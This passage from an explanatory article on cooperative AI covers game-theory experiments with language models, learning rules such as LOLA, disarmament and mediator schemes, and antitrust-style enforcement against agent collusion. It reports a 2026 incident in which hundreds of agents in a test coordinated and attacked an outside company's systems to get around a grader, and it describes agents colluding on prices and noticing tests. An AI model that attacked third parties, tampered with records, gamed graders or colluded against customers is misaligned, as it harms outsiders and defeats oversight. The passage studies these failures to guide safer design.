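Paying is therefore better for the group only if p is above one half. It leaves each player with 20, compared with an expected 4 without paying if the risk is 90 percent, or an expected 36 if the risk is 10 percent.

Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of them paid even when the risk was zero and the money was lost. When the researchers asked separately which plan was worth more, several models gave the right answer for each risk but hardly changed what they paid. More neutral wording made little difference. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the payments at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then moved from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk.

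The researchers also grouped each model with five scripted players. When the scripted players never paid anything, the group couldn't reach its target, so any payment the model made was wasted. Even so, no model settled on paying nothing.

When the risk is high, a group of copies that always pay an equal share looks perfectly cooperative, and testing the copies together can't reveal that they would pay regardless. Mixed groups are more fragile. If five players pay 20 each and the sixth skips the last round and pays 18, the pool holds 118 and misses its target. With a 90 percent risk, the five can expect to keep 2 each instead of 20. The sixth can expect only 2.2, so it also loses by skipping. Huynh and colleagues found that a single partner stopping in the last round often made the group miss its target.

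They also calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. Within any one group, whoever pays least earns most, because everybody shares the same risk. In a population of six agents, the model that paid least therefore took over, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 agents in random groups, the model that paid exactly its share won at moderate and high risk. So a company that picks its agents by comparing their earnings could encourage either paying the least or paying one's share, depending on which agents it compares them with.

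### From experiments to deployed agents

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The models Payne tested have successors, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, among the newest in any of the experiments, are the kind of smaller model that companies might run in large numbers. The findings about particular models are therefore already partly out of date. But models have differed widely in study after study, so there is little reason to expect the next ones to behave alike.

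Few of the nuclear experiments include human players, so a high rate of nuclear use could be due to the game as much as to the models. People might also launch nuclear weapons to win a game. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

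Models might also act differently because they recognize that a situation is invented. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs that a model had noticed a test and changed its behavior to pass it. They found such signs in only 0.34 percent of cases on average. That is reassuring, but a model might notice a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

A deployed agent also has an employer's instructions, tools, documents and usually some human oversight, all of which can change what it does. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing such systems in the form people will use. They also note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the more immediate concern is the advice that models give. We can't infer from Payne's 95 percent figure how often a deployed system would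 recommend a nuclear strike, but his games show that a model can hold back for many turns and then escalate sharply as a deadline approaches, which a short test would miss.

Many of the experiments also pair a model with itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models instead, the models made the socially best choice 6 percentage points less often on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A company that wants to know how its bargaining agent will behave would have to test it against other companies' agents, with its real instructions and with deadlines like those it will face.

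## How can designers make cooperative outcomes more likely?

A company whose agent keeps ending up in costly conflicts can change how the agent chooses or learns. Regulators, market operators and groups of companies can also change the game, for example by adding penalties or removing options. Which change helps depends on the problem. In the game of peace and strike, two agents that trust each other need no new rules. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary maximisers defect even if they trust each other, so cooperation requires changing the payoffs, the options or the way the agents reason.

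### Finding a good equilibrium

Most AI research on games has looked for some equilibrium, good or bad. Conitzer and Oesterheld attribute this partly to researchers often testing on games like chess, where every equilibrium has the same value. Finding any one equilibrium is also easier than finding the best. For a two-player game written out as a table, finding one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution but where finding it can be difficult. Finding the best equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff, is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would also solve many other hard problems quickly, such as planning the shortest route through many cities.

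One obvious method is to check every pairing of a set of actions the first player might use with a set the second might use. If each player has ten actions available, there are about a million pairings, and with thirty there are about 10¹⁸.

These results describe the worst cases. In a small game like peace and strike, anyone can see which equilibrium is best, and the difficulty is getting both agents to play it without leaving either open to exploitation. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, describe agents that manage both. Such an agent starts with an agreed convention, for example "stay peaceful", and keeps track of its regret:

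regret = payoff from the best single action in hindsight − payoff received

If its regret passes a set limit, the agent switches from the convention to an ordinary learning rule. If its partner strikes in every round, staying peaceful gives the agent 0 when striking would have given it 1, so its regret grows by 1 per round. With a limit of 20, the agent loses about 20 before it switches, which averages 0.02 per round over a relationship of 1,000 rounds. Two agents with the same convention never reach the limit and stay peaceful throughout.

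The method has two important limitations. The convention has to be an equilibrium of a single round, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it can only be mutual defection. The agents also need to share a convention. Loftin and his coauthors point out that a group could start every relationship with a secret sequence of moves and refuse to cooperate with anyone who didn't know it. Rival companies would therefore have to publish their agents' conventions or agree on common ones.

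### Changing how agents learn

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is an equilibrium, but programs that learn by trial and error usually end up defecting because each treats the other as a fixed part of the environment.

The earlier choice between grim trigger and permanent defection shows how this happens. With a discount factor of 0.5, two players who both use grim trigger get 6 each, and two who always defect get 2 each. If only one uses grim trigger, it gets 1 and the defector gets 5. Let x be the probability that the row player chooses grim trigger, and y the probability that the column player does. The row player can expect

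u₁ = 2 − x + 3y + 2xy

A naive learner takes y as given and adjusts x in whichever direction raises u₁. The slope is −1 + 2y, so the learner becomes more cooperative only if y is above one half. If both players start at 0.3, the slope is −0.4 for each, and both end up in permanent defection.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule, known as LOLA, that takes the other player's learning into account. It adds a term to the slope:

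η × (effect of y on u₁) × (effect of x on the other player's slope)

where η is the size of the other player's learning step. In this game, the full slope is

−1 + 2y + η × (3 + 2x) × 2

With both players at 0.3 and η at 0.1, this is −0.4 + 0.72 = 0.32, so a LOLA player becomes more cooperative. Its willingness to cooperate makes cooperation more rewarding for the other player, who then learns to cooperate more, and this benefits the LOLA player. Two naive learners with the same starting point must begin above one half to end up cooperating, while two LOLA players need only begin above one sixth.

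Foerster and colleagues trained both kinds of learner 50 times on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The naive learners defected, while the LOLA learners learned tit for tat without being programmed to play it. Switching from naive learning to LOLA also improved an agent's own results, so a self-interested agent would have reason to switch.

Players still need such a rule even when they can see each other's strategies. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), naive learners still learned to defect under these conditions. LOLA's weakness is that it assumes the other player is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because a LOLA player expects to influence its opponent without adapting to the opponent's influence on it. Two LOLA players can even move away from an outcome where both should stay.

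LOLA's calculations are also impractical for large language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) developed a simpler method and tested it on Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. When they trained two agents separately, each to maximise its own score in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both learned to defect and scored 1 point per round.

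A "shaper" then replaces one of the agents. It plays five games of 20 rounds against an opponent that learns after each game, while the shaper learns only after all five. Its training therefore rewards moves that change what the opponent learns. The shaper also sees a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both players have cooperated.

In the Stag Hunt and a more cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper led its opponent to outcomes that were better for both. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and matching pennies, it led the opponent to outcomes it could exploit. The same method can produce an agent that helps its opponents or one that exploits them, so a company that used it would have to check which kind it had trained. The experiment used a tiny model that chose between two labelled actions, so it is only a first sign that shaping works with language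 models. Shaping also works only on opponents that keep learning. Many deployed agents don't change their parameters between encounters, though a company might later retrain its agent on records of those encounters.

### The abilities that cooperation requires

An agent may learn the right strategy for a small game and still lack the skills to cooperate outside it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) groups these skills under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrates them with self-driving cars. A car has to understand whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. It also has to communicate, for example by warning the cars behind it about debris. A driver may let another car into the lane only if that car can commit to crossing the lane rather than staying in it. Institutions could include road pricing that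 reduces congestion or an app that suggests routes that are better for everyone.

Understanding and communication may be enough when agents want the same thing, such as two cars trying to avoid a crash. Commitment matters more when their interests conflict. An agent that understands others well may just be better at spotting whom it can cheat, and a promise to stay peaceful gives little reassurance if an agent planning to strike would make it too. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some abilities useful for cooperation are closely related to those useful for coercion. For example, an agent that can make believable promises may also be able to make believable threats.

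### Changing the options and payoffs

Players can sometimes avoid a bad outcome by giving up options before the game starts. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe "disarmament games", which Deng and Conitzer introduced in 2017. The players take turns removing some of their own strategies, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving up defection all at once would be foolish, because the other player could then defect safely. But the players can give it up gradually by committing to cooperate with at least a certain probability. If the row player cooperates with probability x and the column player with probability y, the row player's expected payoff is

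1 − x + 3y

Raising x by 0.1 therefore lowers the row player's payoff by 0.1 and raises the column player's by 0.3. Suppose the row player first commits to cooperating with probability 0.19, the column player responds with 0.171, and each later increase is nine tenths of the one before. Each increase lowers the payoff of the player who makes it, but the other player's response raises that payoff by 2.7 times as much. If either player stops making increases, the other stops too. The row player's probability approaches 1 and the column player's approaches 0.9, and their payoffs approach 2.7 and 3.1, compared with 1 each for mutual defection.

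In theory, the increases have to go on forever. If the players knew which step was the last, cooperation would fail at that step and therefore at every earlier one, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length. In practice, the players could continue until the steps were too small to matter.

Deng and Conitzer proved that cooperation is always attainable if players can rule out random strategies in this way. If they can't, cooperation may be impossible, and working out whether it is possible is NP-hard. People would find it hard to prove that they will cooperate with a probability of at least 0.19, but programs could do it by adding code that the other side can inspect.

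*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements through disarmament, in which players promise to give up some of their actions. One advantage is that others can check afterwards whether a player kept its promise. But deciding whether a game allows such an improvement is NP-complete, even if only one player gives up actions.

A mediator can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma in a single round, but only if it can act for the players rather than just advise them. Suppose each player can choose its own action or let the mediator choose. If both use the mediator, it cooperates for both; if only one does, it defects for that player. When the other player uses the mediator, a player gets a payoff of 3 by also using it and at most 1 by acting alone. When the other player acts alone, using the mediator means defecting, which is the best choice anyway. Using the mediator is therefore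 never worse than acting alone, and sometimes better.

Payments between players can also help. Suppose the row player makes a binding promise to pay the column player 1.5 for cooperating. Whatever the row player does, the column player now does better by cooperating. Even if the row player defects, it gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the column player gets 1.5, so both do better than under mutual defection. If both make this promise, both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. In "peer incentivisation", agents learn to reward one another, and Hammond and colleagues recommend adapting this method to the most advanced models.

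An outside authority could instead fine players for defecting. A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation becomes the best choice once the expected fine is above 1. If the authority detects only one defection in ten, the fine has to be above 10.

### An incident with hundreds of agents

Pierucci and colleagues want to apply such incentives to whole populations of AI agents. They argue that an agent may ignore its training and written instructions when it would gain by doing so. Their proposed institutions would monitor agents while they work, reward them for following explicit rules and penalise them for violations, so that an agent would do best by complying, whatever its goals.

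An incident in July 2026 shows why designers might want protection that doesn't depend on agents' goals. About 1,200 AI agents in an internal OpenAI test coordinated through an improvised message board, and 684 of them, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test.

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the agents' decision with a theory of large populations of similar agents, in which each agent responds to the population as a whole instead of to particular individuals. According to Graber, the agents already had answers to their tasks but had not obtained them in the intended way. They had read that the grader would check how they got their answers, and many hoped the attack would help them learn about the grader or get around the check.

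In the model, an agent has reason to attack only if

π × (ψ + c) > (1 − π) × η

Here π is the probability the agent gives to the grader checking. The rate at which a single attacker can alter the record of what it did is ψ, and c is what the group's efforts add to the value of attacking. The risk that the agent sees in attacking is η. If c is the largest value that the group's contribution can reach, nobody attacks as long as π is no higher than

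η / (η + ψ + c)

With η at 0.5, ψ at 1 and c at 0.5, this threshold is 25 percent. If the record were ten times harder to alter, so that ψ and c fell to 0.1 and 0.05, the threshold would be 77 percent. If the agents could not alter it at all, the threshold would be 100 percent, and no agent with any doubt about the check would attack, provided that attacking carried some risk. This is true however much the agents care about the group and however great they think the risk is, so a designer wouldn't need to know either.

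In the model, agents also have no reason to attack if they are all certain that the grader doesn't check. But announcing this would defeat the purpose of the test, because agents could cheat freely. Graber therefore recommends records that agents can't alter. Making detection more credible also helps, for instance with decoy files that raise an alarm when used. In the example, raising η from 0.5 to 4 lifts the threshold from 25 to 73 percent. The alarms would have to be real, since agents that watch others attack for days without consequences will stop fearing the alarms. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until a week after activity on the message board had wound down.

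The model also implies that a more believable check gives agents more reason to tamper with the evidence. The grader in OpenAI's test didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores. Adding such a check would not have prevented the attack, because the agents already believed their methods were being checked.

Graber admits that the result about unalterable records is close to true by definition, because attackers in the model have nothing to gain except altering the record. Real attackers may want other things. Of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or private data, so protecting the record would not remove every reason to steal a solution.

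The incident also depended less on interaction than the theory might suggest. Graber still uses interaction to explain which agents attacked. But in the version of the model that best matches how many attacked and when, agents don't influence one another; they have different beliefs about the grader and react to the same public discoveries. The model takes those discoveries as given, though a handful of coordinating agents made them. A full account would need to explain both the few leaders and the hundreds who followed them.

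### When agents cooperate against everyone else

The main objection to making AI agents more cooperative is that they may use their ability to reach and keep agreements against customers, competitors or the public. The agents on the message board cooperated well with one another, and their cooperation harmed an outside company. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that in some settings people don't want AI systems to cooperate. Companies are supposed to compete on price, and some proposals for AI safety have AI systems compete so that each exposes the other's mistakes.

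Suppose two companies use AI agents to decide how much to produce of two goods. The price of each good is 12 minus the total quantity on sale, and production costs nothing. If both companies compete in both markets, each makes 4 units of each good, the price is 4, and each company earns 32. If they divide the markets, each makes 6 units of one good, the price rises to 6, and each earns 36. Either agent could earn another 9 for one round by entering the other's market. But if it expects entry to cause permanent competition in both markets, it will stay out as long as its discount factor is at least 9/13, or about 0.69. The agents can sustain this division without communicating.

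Evidence from real and simulated markets suggests that this danger is serious. German petrol stations raised their margins after adopting pricing software. In a companion paper to *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) cite a 2020 study by Calvano and others in which simple learning programs, each trained separately, set prices above the competitive level without communicating. A 2024 study by Lin and others found that language models running simulated companies divided markets between them without being told to collude.

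In other studies, some learning methods converge to the competitive outcome under suitable conditions, so the choice of algorithm matters. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that some apparent collusion may come from programs that haven't explored enough. A program that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that undercutting its rival would earn more. Customers pay the higher price either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. More exploration would help a program that hasn't learned enough, but could make little difference to one that has learned that undercutting brings retaliation.

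Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this with language models that ran two competing companies, using six pairings of models and 90 runs under each set of rules. Without rules against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. Under the third set of rules, a public rulebook listed violations, penalties and ways for a company to return to good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the public market results, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs.

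This is good evidence that enforcement works better than a prohibition alone, at least in a simple market where the authority sees everything that matters. Real markets are harder to watch. The penalties depended on visible market results, so more capable agents might look for a way to keep prices high without producing the pattern the authority was checking for. An agent with a bad record might also reappear under a new name.

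Fines may not deter collusion if the authority rarely detects it. In the example with two goods, suppose the fine is 20 and the authority catches one case in ten. The expected fine is only 2, so dividing the markets is worth 34, still more than the 32 from competing. Leniency for whistleblowers can change this. If only one agent reports the arrangement, it pays nothing and keeps 36, while its partner pays the fine and is left with 16. If both report, the authority spares whichever was first, and each can expect 26. Reporting is now better whatever the other agent does. An agent that foresees that both will report would rather compete from the start, since 32 is more than 26.

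An authority that offers leniency to informers deliberately puts the agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as the prosecutor does in the story that gave the game its name. Agents that are very good at escaping such dilemmas, by reading each other's code or by punishing informers in later rounds, would be harder to police. Training agents to cooperate could therefore make leniency less effective.

A regulator could also test agents in secret. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine one that runs copies of trading agents in simulated markets, where it can detect harmful strategies more easily, and charges real fines for what the copies do. Suppose an agent gains 100 dollars by using such a strategy in a real market, and one session in 20 is a simulation. The strategy stops paying if

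F × 1/20 > 100 × 19/20

where F is the fine, so F must be above 1,900 dollars. This works only if the agent can't tell a simulation from a real market. Safety researchers usually worry about models that suspect a test, because their good behavior may not carry over to real use. Here the suspicion is useful as long as the agent has it in real markets too.

The agent also has to estimate the chance that it is in a simulation, and philosophers disagree about how. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin before each real trading session and runs one simulation first if it lands heads. The agent might put the chance of tails at one half, because the coin is fair. But it might instead say one third, because over many tosses only about one in three sessions, counting simulated ones, follows tails. The size of the fine needed to deter the agent could depend on which view it takes.

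Even with these measures, a designer still has to decide which agreements to allow. Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare. By that standard, the two companies cooperate successfully when they divide the markets, unless their customers' welfare counts too. A cooperative agent therefore needs to take account of people who are not part of the agreement. Its developer could train it to refuse deals that harm them, but the agent would often have to judge the harm without knowing much about them.

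### Testing agents together

Developers can find some of these problems before release by testing agents in groups. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies develop and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They recommend measuring how well agents cooperate and how easily others can exploit them. They also recommend checking whether groups gain dangerous abilities that their members lack, such as getting past safeguards, and running longer, more open-ended simulations to show which kinds of agent become more common as companies copy the successful ones.

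Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Ten models with four sets of instructions each make 40 agents. That allows 780 pairs of different agents and 9,880 groups of three. Testers will have to concentrate on agents that are likely to meet and on situations where a failure would do serious harm. They can also have some agents try to provoke, deceive or corrupt the others, since agents in real use will sometimes meet opponents that do this.

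Hammond and colleagues also call for research on how well such tests predict what happens after release. Financial regulation offers a model, because regulators already supervise many interacting programs and can reconstruct what went wrong, as they did after the flash crash. Doing the same for AI agents would require records of what each agent did and on whose behalf, kept where the agents can't change them.

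The tests should measure what happens to outsiders too. If testers looked only at the agents' earnings in the example with two goods, they would prefer the pair that earned 36 each to the pair that earned 32. They would also have to record prices to see that customers were paying 6 instead of 4.
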